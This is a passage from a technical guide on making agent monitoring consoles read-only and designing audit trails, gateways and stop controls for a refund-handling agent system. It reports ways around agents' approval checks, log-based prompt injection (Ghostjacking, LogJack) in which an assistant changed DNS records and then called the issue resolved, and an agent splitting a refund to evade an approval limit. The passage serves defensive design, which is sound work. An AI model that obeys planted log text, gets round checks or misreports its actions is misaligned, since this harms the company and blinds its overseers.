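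The 76 remaining outcomes in Gemini's Plan mode include reads as well as writes. One of Gemini CLI's helper agents, which has only the built-in reading tools, scored the equivalent of about 69 outcomes in the same mode, so most of the 76 were probably reads. To evaluate a monitoring console, administrators should count only state changes, and a read-only console has to score zero.

Chen and colleagues also compared checks on requests with limits on resources. Codex recognises certain delete commands and normally asks for approval before running them, but the researchers found ways to give the same commands without triggering the check, and used them in eight tests. Codex deleted the files without approval in the five tests on files inside the workspace. It could not delete the files outside the workspace in the other three, because a sandbox limited which files any program it started could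 change. OpenCode has no such sandbox, so when the researchers avoided its check in a similar way, the agent could delete files outside the workspace without the user's approval. Like the restricted role in Postgres, the Codex sandbox still applied after the earlier check had failed.

Codex also includes a reviewing agent, Guardian, which runs under a profile labelled read-only. Under ordinary conditions, the profile successfully restricted Guardian's access to files. But Guardian could still produce 27 outcomes in which it changed something else, mostly the state of running shells and terminals. In one case, it cancelled uncommitted changes in a database through a connection that was already open. Two further outcomes depended on administrator rights that the test conditions had given it. A console running under such a profile could likewise disrupt a database even if it couldn't edit files.

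These results apply to August 2026 versions of the software. The researchers reported the ways around the checks to OpenAI and OpenCode on 25 September, but note that this does not mean either has confirmed the findings. System authority is a lower bound, because the researchers may have missed a route. The percentages would be different for a monitoring console, which usually has fewer tools than a coding agent. But a console with a built-in shell, or with an assistant that has one, would have the same weakness as OpenCode's Plan mode.

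### Untrusted text in monitoring data

Monitoring data can also cause a state change by influencing whoever reads it. The refund desk's logs contain customers' messages, so anyone who contacts the desk can put text into them. If an administrator asks an AI assistant to review the logs, the assistant's language model receives this text along with the administrator's instructions and may follow a customer's text as an instruction. This is called indirect prompt injection.

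Researchers from the security company Tenet demonstrated the risk at the DEF CON conference in August 2026 with an attack they call Ghostjacking. SC Media's *‘GhostJacking’ attack turns error logs into indirect prompt injections* describes one demonstration, in which an assistant could read logs from Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, through one connection and change Cloudflare settings through another. Cloudflare's firewall had blocked a hostile request and recorded its text. When a user asked the assistant to review the blocked request, the assistant followed the instructions in it and changed DNS records, which determine where a domain's web traffic and email go. SecurityWeek's *‘Ghostjacking’ Attack Uses Poisoned Logs to Turn AI Agents Bad* reports that the assistant then described the issue as resolved.

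The connection for reading the logs may have been strictly read-only, but it became part of a route for changes because the same assistant also had write access elsewhere. An administrator who checks each connection separately would miss this.

Tenet, which sells protection against such attacks, reports that the attack worked nine times out of ten against Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. If that means ten trials, a 95 per cent confidence interval for the true rate runs from about 55 to almost 100 per cent. The number of exposed companies is even less certain. Infosecurity Magazine's *“Ghostjacking” Exploits AI Agents’ Trusted Access to Evade Firewall Controls* states that half of Fortune 500 companies are vulnerable, but its figures are the shares that use Cloudflare (42 per cent) or Datadog (48 per cent), and many of these companies may have no assistant with write access. Tenet found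 at least 48 organisations with a potentially vulnerable Cloudflare setup.

*LogJack* (2026) reports a more systematic test, in which eight models acting as debugging agents were given five types of cloud log containing planted instructions. Each model completed 160 trials under each of three sets of instructions. Under the "active" set, the share of trials in which a model ran the planted command word for word ranged from 0 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 86.2 per cent.

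Tenet's rate of nine in ten was also for Claude Code running Sonnet 4.6, so the same model resisted every planted command in one study and usually followed the planted text in the other. The studies used different attacks and surrounding software, and measuring only word-for-word execution misses less direct influence. A company still can't rely on one good test result for its model, because an attacker can try other wording.

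Filters have mixed results. In *LogJack*, detection tools from AWS, Google Cloud and Microsoft Azure and an open-source classifier all missed planted text because its log formatting disguised it. But *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites an experiment in which a filter designed around the structure of monitoring data blocked such attacks without making the agents worse at their normal work, possibly because structure allows stricter rules. For example, a filter can reject an error code that isn't a number. The refund desk couldn't apply this rule to customers' complaints, which may contain any text.

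Eye Security found that outsiders could plant text in the logs of OpenClaw, an agent that reads its own logs to solve problems. In the company's test, OpenClaw detected the planted text and raised an alert. GitLab's *GHSA-g27f-9qjv-22pm* (2026), an entry in a vulnerability database, lists all OpenClaw versions before 2026.2.13 as affected because they logged outside text without neutralising it or limiting its length. Tenable's *The Trifecta* describes an earlier vulnerability of this type in Gemini Cloud Assist, Google's assistant for managing cloud services.

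The most reliable defence is to give the assistant that reads logs no write access, including through other connections. Planted text can then make the assistant's answer wrong, but can't make it change anything directly. Tenet recommends that a person approve every command and that companies block outgoing network connections by default. It also argues that the real fix is software that watches an agent's behaviour and stops it, which is close to what Tenet sells. These measures are useful for an assistant that must have write access, but an assistant that only explains logs to administrators doesn't need write access.

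A wrong answer can still cause harm if someone acts on it. In another Tenet demonstration, an assistant built into the error-tracking service Sentry read a false error report and presented the attacker's suggested repair as its own conclusion. A coding agent acted on that conclusion and ran the attacker's code. The refund desk's console should therefore show the original log entry and its source next to any summary, and no other agent should receive the summary as an instruction. The console also has to display log entries as plain text. If it treated them as part of the web page, a script in a customer's message could run in the administrator's browser and use the administrator's access to other systems.

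### Building the refund desk's console

The refund desk's administrators can avoid most of these problems by giving the console its own copy of the data. The registry, the broker and the other systems send their data to a separate monitoring store, and the console reads only from this store. The console has no connection to the agents, the customer database or the payment service. The disadvantage is that the console shows changes late. If the store receives updates once a minute, the console may show a refund as awaiting approval for up to a minute after an employee has approved it. The company must also protect the customer data in this second copy.

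If a program logs in to the desk's systems to copy data, an attacker may be able to misuse that program's credentials instead of the console's. It is safer for the systems to send the data themselves, as agents do with heartbeats. The administrators still have to collect some data, such as container metrics from the kubelet, but they can do this with a small program that has permission only to read metrics and accepts no requests from the console.

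Copying messages could also slow down the agents. If the monitoring store stops accepting messages and the broker makes senders wait, a fault in the monitoring system could stop refunds. The broker should therefore drop messages for the console when the console's queue is full, and the console should show that some are missing. The audit trail must not have such gaps, so it needs a separate data feed.

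The administrators then grant one permission for each kind of data:

| Data | Permission on the monitoring side | Permissions to withhold |
|---|---|---|
| Owners, capabilities and permissions of agents | Read registry entries | Create or edit entries |
| Messages between agents | Receive copies from the broker | Send messages |
| Container metrics | Read metrics from the kubelet | Any access to nodes/proxy |
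| Orders and refunds | Select chosen columns from the copy | Any access to the live database |
| Agents' logs | Read entries | Edit or delete entries, or change how long they are kept |

Separate permissions take more work to set up than a single broad one, but they make excess access easier to find. If the program that collects metrics has permission to read customers' orders, an administrator can see at once that something is wrong. The company can also let someone see the map of agents without letting them read customers' messages.

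The console should have no write credentials and no pass-through, which is a function that forwards a user's request to an agent or tool. The tab for sending test messages in Solace's web console is a pass-through. Others are less obvious, such as a "refresh" button that makes every agent do work to report its status, or a "replay" button that runs a recorded task again and could pay a customer twice. In the refund desk's console, "refresh" should only reread the monitoring store, and "replay" should only display the recorded steps. An administrator who needs to approve a refund or stop an agent should use a separate interface with its own login.

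The administrators enforce these limits in the resources themselves, so they still apply if the console has a bug or an attacker controls it. The monitoring store gives the console a role that can only read data. The broker rejects any message from the monitoring account. Network rules block traffic from the console's machine to the agents, the kubelet and the payment service. If the console has an AI assistant, the assistant uses the same restricted role and has no other connections.

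### Testing by attempting forbidden outcomes

To test whether the console is read-only, the administrators try to change the system's state through it. They can adapt the method of Chen and colleagues by listing forbidden outcomes without specifying how they might happen. "A customer receives money" is better than "the console sends a payment request" because it also covers ways of paying the customer that the administrators haven't thought of.

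The testers need a copy of the refund desk with a dummy payment service, since a successful attempt on the real desk would send real money. They use the console's own credentials, through its screens and directly from other programs. After each attempt, they check the resource itself. An error message in the console is weak evidence that the attempt failed, because the connector may report an error after the database has already made the change.

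Each test also needs a control in which an account with the right permissions produces the same outcome. Otherwise, the testers might conclude that the console can't pay customers when in fact the dummy payment service was switched off.

Suppose the company had an older console and tested it for 20 forbidden outcomes. The testers managed to cause five:

| Forbidden outcome | How the old console allowed it | What prevents it in the new console |
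|---|---|---|
| A customer receives money | A test message to the payments agent | The monitoring account can't send messages |
| An order changes | A query that ended the connector's read-only transaction | The console has no access to the live database |
| The records agent's queries fail | A setting changed on a shared database connection | The console has its own store and connections |
| A command runs in an agent's container | "Get" permission on nodes/proxy | Permission for metrics only, and a blocked network port |
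| An agent gains a permission | Planted log text, followed by an assistant that could edit the registry | The assistant has no write access |

The old console could cause 5 of the 20 outcomes, or 25 per cent, and any one of these proves that it isn't read-only. If the new console scores zero, it may still be able to change the system through a route that the tests missed, or in a way that isn't on the list. The network rules and restricted accounts give the administrators a separate reason to trust the result, because they block whole groups of routes, including ones that nobody has tried.

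The result also applies only to the configuration the testers examined. A new version of the connector, an additional permission or another tool for the assistant could create a way to change the system, so the administrators should rerun the tests after each such change. They should also rerun them when the developers change the refund desk itself. For example, a new stored function in the database could allow the program that copies the data to change orders, even if the console stays the same.

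## Where to record actions, and where approvals and stop commands belong

The refund desk's console can tolerate a few missing messages. The audit trail can't, so the company has to choose carefully where to record its agents' actions. When the payments agent refunds a customer 40 euros, software could record the payment at five points between the language model and the money:

- The agent writes its own account of what it did.
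- The agent's framework, the library that connects the model to its tools, records each tool call.
- A passive observer receives copies of the traffic between agents and tools.
- A gateway records each call before passing it on.
- The payment service logs the transfer.

| Capture point | What it sees | What it misses | Who could falsify it | What happens if it fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's own account | The agent's stated reasons and actions | Anything the agent omits or gets wrong | The agent, or anyone who can influence its text | Agents continue without a record |
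| Framework | Each call made through the framework, with its details | Calls that bypass the framework | Anyone who can change the agent's program, perhaps including the agent | Agents continue, unless the framework waits for a reply |
| Passive observer | Traffic on the channels it receives | Other channels, dropped copies and encrypted content | Whoever runs the observer, or can send messages under an agent's name | Agents continue, and nobody may notice the gap |
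| Gateway | Every call that passes through it, including refused calls | Calls by another route, and what a tool does internally | Whoever controls the gateway | Calls stop or go through unrecorded, depending on its settings |
| Tool or resource | Every request it receives, by any route | Reasons, earlier steps and calls refused before they arrived | Whoever runs the tool | The tool stops or continues unrecorded, depending on its settings |

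Only the agent's own account contains its reasons for acting. If the payments agent writes that it paid because the parcel arrived broken, an investigator learns what to check next. This isn't proof, because the agent may have copied the reason from a customer's message. *AgentWall* (2026) describes a safety layer for agents on a user's own computer. The layer avoids this problem by writing its log independently of the agent's program. The log shows whether the layer allowed each call, but allowing a payment doesn't prove that the customer received the money.

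Recording in the framework is easy to set up, but the recording code often runs inside the same program as the agent. *ElephantBroker* (2026) therefore combines a hook in the framework, which checks every tool call, with a proxy between the agent and the language model. The proxy can catch requests for tool calls that bypass the hook.

Another company keeps the payment service's log, so the refund desk's agents and staff can't edit it. The log also includes payments made by routes that nobody at the desk thought of. However, it identifies only the account used to request the transfer. When the records agent had test access to the payment service, the log could have distinguished it from the payments agent only if each had its own credentials.

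The resource that records an action also has to be the one that carries it out. According to Kubernetes' *Auditing*, audit records begin inside the API server, which produces an event at each stage of a request. This works well for recording requests to that server, but it also meant that the log missed the command a researcher sent directly to a kubelet.

A tool can also do more than the agent asked. *AgentBouncer* (2026) describes a system that intercepts the network requests and system calls made by software engineering agents' tools. A system call is a program's request to the operating system, for example to open a file. If a faulty payment tool sent the customer list to a stranger along with each refund, a gateway in front of the tool would record only the refund. AgentBouncer could detect the separate request containing the customer list and block it.

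### Passive observer or gateway

A passive observer has no power over the agents but can miss events, while a gateway has that power and can block each action until it has recorded it.

*Sentinel Agents for Secure and Trustworthy Agentic AI in Multi-Agent Systems* (Gosmar and Dahl, 2026) compares designs for Sentinels, components that watch messages between agents for attacks and errors. A Sentinel acting as a "continuous listener" subscribes to all messages in a shared space. It has the broadest view and adds no delay, but it can't block a message before delivery. A Sentinel acting as a proxy can block messages, but it adds delay and can become a single point of failure.

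In a test on 1,000 synthetic messages, half of them attacks, a listener using the language model Gemma 4 12B detected 419 of the 500 attacks and wrongly flagged 57 of the 500 harmless messages. The harmless messages were deliberately difficult, so ordinary traffic may produce fewer false alarms. Each inspection took an average of 9.5 seconds on a laptop.

A gateway that used this method would delay every message by about 9.5 seconds. A listener can inspect messages while the agents keep working, but the payments agent may have sent the money before the alert arrives. At this speed, one laptop can inspect only about 380 messages an hour, so on a busy day the alerts would arrive later and later.

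An observer can also miss events. The prototype keeps messages in memory and delivers each at most once, so a restart can lose some. Gosmar and Dahl suggest a more durable message broker for real use. They also point out that nothing monitors the Sentinels, so if one crashes, the agents continue without protection and nobody is alerted.

A gateway can hold a payment request until the audit store has recorded it. The gateway writes down the request, waits for the store to confirm the entry, sends the request to the payment service and then records the reply. If the gateway crashes after sending the request but before recording the reply, the trail contains a request without a result, so an investigator knows to check with the payment service. If an observer crashes at the same moment, the trail may have no record of the request.

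TrueFoundry, which sells a gateway, argues that recording and enforcement belong together. Its gateway also logs the calls it blocks, and TrueFoundry calls the resulting trail "complete by construction for every governed hop". That covers only calls that go through the gateway. If the payments agent has its own key to the payment service, it can make payments that never appear in the trail. *Runtime Control for AI Agents* (2026) classifies this as a structural failure, separate from a wrong decision about a call that did reach the controller. Giving the key only to the gateway prevents this failure.

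But this makes the gateway a more attractive target. *Mandato* (2026) proposes a partial remedy. Its gateway compares each tool call with a mandate, a digitally signed statement of which tools an agent may use, within what limits, for how long and on whose behalf. An attacker who controlled the gateway without having the signing key could still make payments, but couldn't produce a valid mandate for them. The paper presents a plan for measuring the system's speed and the completeness of its records, but no results yet.

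A gateway can also interfere with agents by mistake. In AgentWall's benchmark, a rule that blocked one file path also blocked a longer path that began the same way, when the system should have asked the user about the longer one. An observer with the same faulty rule would only have raised a false alarm.

*Don't Prompt Your Agents. Equip Them* (2026) argues that recording actions afterwards is "completely insufficient" in finance, healthcare and defence. Its design suspends irreversible actions, such as transferring money or sending an external email, until a person approves them. This is a good argument for payments, since the company may never get the money back. It is weaker for order lookups, which change nothing and can be logged by the database itself. The refund desk could therefore put a gateway in front of the payment service and use a passive observer for the messages on its broker.

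### What the Aegis gateway achieved

*AEGIS* (Yuan, Su and Zhao, 2026) describes a gateway that works with 14 agent frameworks and combines two of the capture points. A hook in the framework intercepts each tool call and sends it to the separate gateway, which extracts the text from the call, searches it for 22 suspicious patterns and applies the organisation's policies. The gateway then allows the call, blocks it or holds it for a person to review. It records every decision in a tamper-evident trail.

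Nian and colleagues use Aegis in "Auditable Agents" as evidence that recording and control before execution are practical:

| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| 48 selected attacks | Blocked all 48 |
| 500 harmless tool calls | 6 false positives (1.2%) |
| Delay over 1,000 consecutive calls | Median 8.3 ms, 95th percentile 14.7 ms |

The 8.3-millisecond delay is negligible for agents, because it adds less than 1 per cent to the 1 to 30 seconds a language model commonly takes to respond. A chart in the AEGIS paper gives slightly different values, including 16.1 milliseconds for the 95th percentile, but the conclusion is the same. The researchers measured a local installation, so a gateway in a distant data centre would take longer. Gosmar and Dahl cite another system in which the communication protocol added about 7.2 milliseconds to each handoff between agents. Judging by both figures, an extra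 stop in the path adds little delay, and the length of the delay depends mainly on how the gateway checks each call.

Writing the record can be even faster. *Governed MCP* (2026) reports that adding an entry to its audit log takes 0.73 microseconds. That is too short to include sending the entry to another machine and waiting for confirmation. A company would want that confirmation before paying out money.

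The result for attacks is less convincing. Yuan and colleagues curated the 48 attacks from known techniques, and their gateway looks for patterns typical of those techniques. They acknowledge that it may miss new variants. The attacks also differ from the refund desk's most likely problem, a request to pay 340 euros without approval. Such a request contains no suspicious text, so the pattern search would not flag it. The company would have to write a policy about amounts and approvals, and the results on the 48 attacks don't show how well such a policy would work.

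The false positive rate may also differ elsewhere. All six false positives were legitimate database queries that used "or" in their search conditions. If the records agent often searches for an order by order number or email address, the gateway could flag far more than 1.2 per cent of its queries. Yuan and colleagues suggest exceptions for particular tools, which would reduce false alarms but also remove some protection.

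The two papers aren't independent evidence, because Aojie Yuan and Yue Zhao are authors of both. Nian and colleagues acknowledge that all of their evidence comes from their own tools and that independent replication would strengthen it.

Aegis's most important limitation for audits is that it didn't capture the full delegation chain. Its records identify the session and the agent that made the call, but not everyone who passed the task on. At the refund desk, the trail would show that the payments agent sent 340 euros, but might not show which customer's message or which handoff from the intake agent led to the payment. TrueFoundry records the agent that made each call and the user it acted for. It describes tracing an action back through every delegation step as part of a fuller system it is still building.

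The hook is another weak point because Aegis doesn't cover calls made outside the framework it has modified. An agent that can run its own code may be able to bypass the gateway, and the test results apply only to calls that reached the gateway.

### Halting or continuing when recording fails

Suppose the audit store stops accepting entries just as the payments agent sends a request to refund 40 euros. The gateway can either halt, which makes the customer wait, or let the refund through without a record.

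An attacker who disables the audit store can steal money unseen if the gateway continues without it, or disrupt the company by stopping all refunds if the gateway halts.

Vault, a widely used system for storing passwords and keys, doesn't respond to requests when none of its enabled audit devices can record them. According to HashiCorp's *Audit devices*, this is because ignoring such failures "opens an avenue for attack". A fault in logging can therefore stop everything that depends on Vault. HashiCorp's *Recover blocked audit devices* gives the example of a network outage between Vault and the place where it sends its log.

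Kubernetes lets administrators choose among three audit logging modes, which are listed in *audit.go*, Debian's copy of a Kubernetes source file. By default, the API server sends audit events in batches and doesn't make requests wait for them. In "blocking" mode, it waits for the log before responding. Only "blocking-strict" mode makes a request fail if the server can't log its arrival. An administrator who chooses "blocking" because of its name may wrongly believe that it prevents unrecorded requests from going ahead.

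Designers must make a similar choice about what a gateway does when the component that approves or denies calls fails. *Faramesh* (2026) describes a system that denies every action if this component crashes, takes too long or loses its connection, so the agent may have to wait.

*Audit-First Rollback Semantics for Safety-Critical Deployment Pipelines* (2026) argues that a robot should return to the state shown in the audit trail when a software update fails partway, because a half-installed ability to grasp objects could cause dangerous movements. Otherwise, new records may name a software version that wasn't running, and these errors can remain after the repair. The paper explains that many cloud services instead keep running after a failed update because a half-updated web service can still serve its users, and an outage is usually worse.

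The refund desk may be unable to take back a transfer, so it can't rely on this remedy and has to record the request before paying. If the store is unavailable, the gateway should queue the refund and tell the customer about the delay. Waiting an hour for 40 euros is annoying, but an unrecorded payment may be impossible to explain later. An agent that orders urgent medicine might need a different rule, because the delay itself could injure someone.

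Order lookups can continue if the gateway saves their entries on its own disk and forwards them later, but they have to stop when the disk is full. The company accepts that it could lose the saved entries if the disk fails.

When the store recovers, the gateway must not simply repeat every refund that has no recorded result, because some may have succeeded. Each refund needs a unique number so the payment service can recognise a repeated request and refuse to pay twice.

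With a second audit store, refunds have to halt less often. Vault keeps responding as long as one of its enabled audit devices can record requests. If each of the refund desk's stores were unavailable 1 per cent of the time, relying on a single store would halt refunds for about 88 hours a year. Two stores that failed independently would both be unavailable for less than an hour a year. In practice, they may share a network or a power supply and fail together. If the gateway accepts a record in either store, an investigator has to read both, because each may lack entries that the other contains.

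### A separate path for commands

Approving a refund, pausing or stopping an agent, and changing an agent's settings all change state, so the refund desk handles them in a control service separate from its console. Employees should sign in to this service under their own names and have only the permissions they need. For example, the person who approves refunds doesn't need permission to change the 200-euro limit.

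The control service also has to record every command, including those it refuses. *MIVAIS* (Stähle, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) describes a research platform where people and software agents act on a shared environment through the same permission guard, and the system logs what both do. If the refund desk did this, the log would record an employee's attempt to approve her own refund, just as it would an agent's.

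An approval should release one specific payment that the gateway is holding. If the employee instead told the payments agent to go ahead, the agent could change the amount or recipient afterwards.

Aegis holds individual calls, but pauses the whole agent while it waits for a reviewer. It checks for a decision every two seconds and stops waiting after five minutes. This would suit a security team that watches its screens all day. At the refund desk, one 340-euro refund awaiting approval would prevent the payments agent from handling any smaller ones, and a reviewer at lunch could miss the five-minute limit. The desk could instead store the held request in the control service and let the agent continue with other work.

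A stop command needs to work even if the agent doesn't cooperate. A message asking the payments agent to stop is useless if the agent is stuck or an attacker controls it. The control service can instead tell the gateway to refuse the agent's calls. If the agent might be able to reach the payment service without going through the gateway, an administrator also has to revoke its credentials there. Neither measure recalls a transfer already under way, so the administrator still has to check for payments without a recorded result.

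Stopping an agent must also remain possible when the audit store is unavailable. *AuthGuard-R* (2026) describes a gate for robots that rejects ordinary actions when a check fails, but permits a small set of emergency actions, such as stopping movement or asking a person for help, under a separate policy. The refund desk could similarly allow "stop the payments agent" without a working audit store, keep a local record and copy it to the audit trail later. Restarting the agent doesn't belong in the emergency set, because it allows payments to resume.

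### One screen or two

*A Lightweight and Flexible Mobile Agent Platform Tailored to Management Applications* (Gavalas, 2011) describes a platform that combines viewing and control on one screen. Its agents are programs that travel between machines to collect data about a network, and they don't use a language model. An administrator can see which agents are running on a machine, with details such as their arrival time and status, and can select one to suspend it, resume it or change how often it collects data.

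The lists that supply this screen contain a reference to each running agent, which the server on that machine can use to operate that agent. The same remote service reports on the agents and carries out the administrator's commands, so anyone who gains the administrator's access to view the list can also control the agents. This may have been acceptable for agents that mostly read network statistics, but it would be dangerous for an agent that sends money.

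Gosmar and Dahl separate detection, decision and display. Sentinels detect suspicious messages and report them to a Coordinator, which decides whether to quarantine an agent. Alerts reach dashboards through a separate feed, so an administrator can watch them without access to the Coordinator.

Separating detection from decision also limits the damage from false alarms. In a test of longer conversations, a check based on behaviour alone flagged all 25 harmless conversations in which someone legitimately repeated a question. Gosmar and Dahl recommend that the Coordinator treat this check as a signal, not a verdict. Yet the prototype's Coordinator quarantines any agent that sends more than eight messages in ten seconds, which the Sentinel counts as a burst. On a busy morning, this rule could quarantine the refund desk's intake agent even if all its messages were legitimate.

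The prototype also has less separation than the design, because one Sentinel service both supplies alerts and accepts changes to its settings, such as switching off inspection by a language model or changing where the Coordinator's alerts go. Unless a company restricts these functions separately, someone who can read the alerts could also disable them. Quarantine only drops the agent's messages, so a quarantined payments agent with its own connection to the payment service could still send money.

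A good argument for putting monitoring and controls on one console is that an administrator can stop an agent faster. Suppose the payments agent is sending a wrong refund of 200 euros every ten seconds. If the administrator who notices needs 30 seconds to find and sign in to a separate system, the delay costs the company 600 euros. Some newer systems combine the two functions. The Aegis dashboard shows live activity and the queue of calls awaiting approval. *SENTINEL-RL* (2026) describes a system for security teams in which software can take reversible measures, such as quarantining an email inbox, after another agent has checked the reasoning. For commands in a more restricted tier, an analyst has to click an approval button on the dashboard.

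However, one screen can display two services with separate permissions. The refund desk's monitoring service supplies the map and the logs, and its account can't change anything. A stop button next to each agent opens the control service, where the administrator is already signed in under her own name. This saves her most of the 30 seconds, and an attacker who steals only the monitoring account still can't stop or start an agent.

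The shared screen also creates a smaller risk. An attacker who controls the page could display one agent's name while sending a command about another, or use the administrator's open session to send commands without her knowledge. The control service should therefore show its own confirmation, with the exact agent and command, outside the monitoring page. For changes that let money move, such as approving a refund or restarting the payments agent, it should also require her to confirm with a physical security key.

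The company can also set a spending limit at the gateway, so that it depends less on a fast response. With a limit of 2,000 euros an hour, the faulty agent could make ten wrong payments of 200 euros before the gateway held the rest. A limit on the number of calls isn't a good substitute. Aegis allows each agent 100 requests a minute, which would allow 20,000 euros of these payments a minute.

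## What each record must contain

The company has to choose the fields in each record before its agents start work, because the bookkeeper can't reliably add missing facts afterwards. If the gateway records every payment but each entry contains only a time, an agent and a tool, she can see that the payments agent used the payment service on Tuesday at 10:31, but not how much it paid, who received the money or who approved it.

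### From an auditor's questions to fields

The choice is easier if the company first lists the questions an auditor may ask about any action:

- *What did the agent do, and what was the result?* The record needs the action, its arguments and the result. For a refund, the arguments are the amount, the order and the receiving account.
- *When did it happen?* The record needs the times of the request, the decision and the result.
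- *Which software did it?* The record needs the identity and version of both the agent and the model.
- *What led to it?* The record needs the task, the delegation chain and the parent step, which is the step that directly caused this one.
- *What allowed it?* The record needs the authority used, the rule applied, the decision and any approver.
- *Was this the first attempt?* The record needs all retries and refusals.

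The record should contain both the model name the developer requested and the name of the version that answered, because a general name may lead to a different version later. *How OpenTelemetry Traces LLM Calls, Agent Reasoning, and MCP Tools* (2026), from the database vendor Greptime, gives the example of a request for "gpt-4o" answered by "gpt-4o-2024-08-06". The agent's own version number also has to change whenever a developer edits its instructions, because even a small edit can change what the agent does, as in the shared-memory experiments by Abrahamsson and colleagues.

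The parent step connects an action to the request behind it. For the deleted file in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI*, an auditor could use the parent step to trace agent B's entry back to agent A's request. She could follow parent steps to reconstruct the whole delegation chain, but she could not trace it past a missing entry. For payments, storing the full chain with the action is safer.

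The chain doesn't show that the agent was allowed to pay, so the authority field identifies the permission and the credential behind the payment.

The rule needs a version number too. If the company raises its limit from 200 to 400 euros in November, an unapproved 350-euro refund from October will look acceptable to a reader who knows only the new limit. The approver field needs separate values for "not required" and "unknown", for the same reason that the map of agents needs them for permissions.

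### The record of a 350-euro refund

Suppose a customer writes on Tuesday morning that a chair arrived broken and asks for 350 euros back. This is the complete record of the refund, with invented values:

| Field | Value |
|---|---|
| Record format | Version 4 |
| Refund number | RF-2210, the same for every attempt |
| Task | Customer's message M-8841, received at 10:01:50 |
| Parent step | Step 6, in which the intake agent passed on the case |
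| Delegation chain | Customer C-517, intake agent, payments agent, payment service |
| Agent | Payments agent, version 2.3 |
| Model | General name requested, and exact version that answered |
| Action | Send money through the payment service |
| Arguments | 350 euros, order 7304, account A-77 |
| Authority used | Payment permission P-2, through the gateway's credential |
| Rule applied | Refund rule, version 3: a person must approve refunds above 200 euros |
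| Decision | Held at 10:02:14, released at 10:31:40 |
| Approver | Employee E-112, for 350 euros to account A-77 |
| Refusals | None |
| Attempts | 10:31:41 (no reply) and 10:31:52 (reply received) |
| Result | Payment service accepted transfer T-90871 at 10:31:53 |
| Agent's stated reason | Stored separately as N-3306, unverified |
| Sources | Gateway, control service and payment service |

This information comes from different components at different times. The gateway stores the request before any money moves, the control service adds the approval half an hour later, and the payment service's reply comes last. Each event gets its own entry, and the refund number connects the entries. The record includes the sources so that an auditor who doubts one component can tell which facts came from it.

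Recording both attempts matters because the payment service may have carried out the first one but failed to reply. If the log contained only the second attempt, someone investigating a double payment wouldn't know that the gateway had sent two requests. The customer and the account appear as reference numbers so that someone checking approvals doesn't see personal data they don't need.

### Five dimensions of auditability

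In "Auditable Agents", Nian and colleagues derive the necessary evidence from the form of an auditor's conclusion. They write a complete verdict as

V = (s, c, ν, r, σ)

Here *s* is the action, *c* is its context, and *ν* (nu) is either "comply" or "violate". *r* is the responsible component or chain, and *σ* (sigma) is the guarantee that protects the evidence. The paper assigns one dimension of auditability to each part and measures each dimension in two ways.

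| Dimension | Auditor's question | Measures |
|---|---|---|
| Action recoverability | What happened? | *Action coverage rate*: share of policy-relevant actions that appear in the record. *Record fidelity*: average share of the required fields that survive for each recorded action |
| Lifecycle coverage | In what context? | *Lifecycle phase coverage*: share of phases that appear in the record. *Gap burden*: total length of the missing phases, in time or steps |
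| Policy checkability | Can the auditor decide whether the action complied? | *Structural policy decidability rate*: share of rules that the record can settle. *Audit detection latency*: time from a violation until the record can reveal it |
| Responsibility attribution | Who was responsible? | *Attribution completeness*: share of policy-relevant actions with a full chain. *Attribution chain depth*: average number of chain members recovered |
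| Evidence integrity | Can the auditor trust the evidence? | *Integrity strength*: a level from 0 (no protection) to 3 (signed records). *Verification cost*: time needed to check the whole record |

The lifecycle measures cover the phases of a run, such as approvals, retries, fallbacks and handoffs. Suppose the payments agent asks to refund 350 euros, and the gateway refuses because nobody has approved it. The agent then sends two refunds of 175 euros, each below the approval limit. If the log contained every detail of both refunds but not the refusal, an auditor would see two ordinary payments and might never suspect that the agent had split the amount to get around the rule. Nian and colleagues describe the same problem with an email that an agent rewrites and resends after a policy check blocks it.

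Two systems that each record nine of ten phases have the same phase coverage, but the missing phase may contain one step in one system and a thousand in the other, which is why the paper also measures gap burden. An auditor who sees no approval phase cannot tell from either measure whether nobody approved the payment or nobody recorded the approval. The paper suggests explicit markers at the start and end of each phase, but treats the problem as unsolved. At the refund desk, the gateway could write "approval not required" for each small refund, so that a missing approval entry would always indicate a fault.

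How soon a problem can be detected depends on both what the evidence contains and when it reaches the trail. If the control service delivers its approvals only at midnight, nobody can identify an unapproved refund made at 10:31 a.m. until about thirteen and a half hours later.

The paper measures chain depth by counting backwards from the component that acted and stopping at the first gap. The chain for the 350-euro refund has four members: the customer, the intake agent, the payments agent and the payment service. If the log omitted only the payments agent, the depth would be one, even though the auditor would still know about the customer and the intake agent. This is strict but reasonable, because she couldn't show how the request got from the intake agent to the payment service. When several agents jointly influence an action, there may be no single chain, so the paper instead uses a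 map of which component influenced which.

Each of the five dimensions can fail while the other four hold. But evidence integrity supports all the others, since someone who can edit the log can also make its coverage and fidelity look perfect. Nian and colleagues argue that any proposed sixth dimension either belongs to one of the five or, like privacy, limits how a company may collect evidence, though they acknowledge that they have no formal proof. A company can use the scheme as a checklist without one.

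### Measuring an incomplete record

The following numbers are invented. Suppose the refund desk carries out ten policy-relevant actions in a morning, all of them payments, and its log contains nine:

action coverage rate = 9 / 10 = 0.9

The company has decided that every entry needs eight fields: time, agent, tool, arguments, result, authority used, parent step and approver. The log never contains the last two:

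record fidelity = 6 / 8 = 0.75

Fidelity covers only the nine recorded actions. With the missing action included, the desk has 54 of the 80 field values it needs, or 67.5 per cent, so either 0.9 or 0.75 alone overstates how complete the record is.

The company also has four rules:

| Rule | Fields needed | Can the auditor decide? |
|---|---|---|
| Only the payments agent may send refunds | Agent, tool | Yes |
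| No refund may exceed 1,000 euros | Arguments | Yes |
| Payments must use the gateway's credential | Authority used | Yes |
| A person must approve refunds above 200 euros | Arguments, approver | No |

structural policy decidability rate = 3 / 4 = 0.75

The auditor can therefore establish that the desk paid the 350 euro refund, but not whether an employee approved it, because the log would be identical either way. Without that approval, the payment violated the rule.

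Even the three positive answers apply only to the nine recorded payments. The tenth could have been 5,000 euros sent by the records agent, which would break the first two rules. The log can't show that a tenth payment happened, so the company needs another source to calculate the log's coverage. It can compare the log with the payment service's list of transfers, or carry out known test actions and count how many appear in the log.

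The coverage rate also gives every action equal weight. In a morning with nine order lookups and one payment, a log that missed only the payment would score the same 0.9. The company should calculate a separate rate for payments and aim for 1.0.

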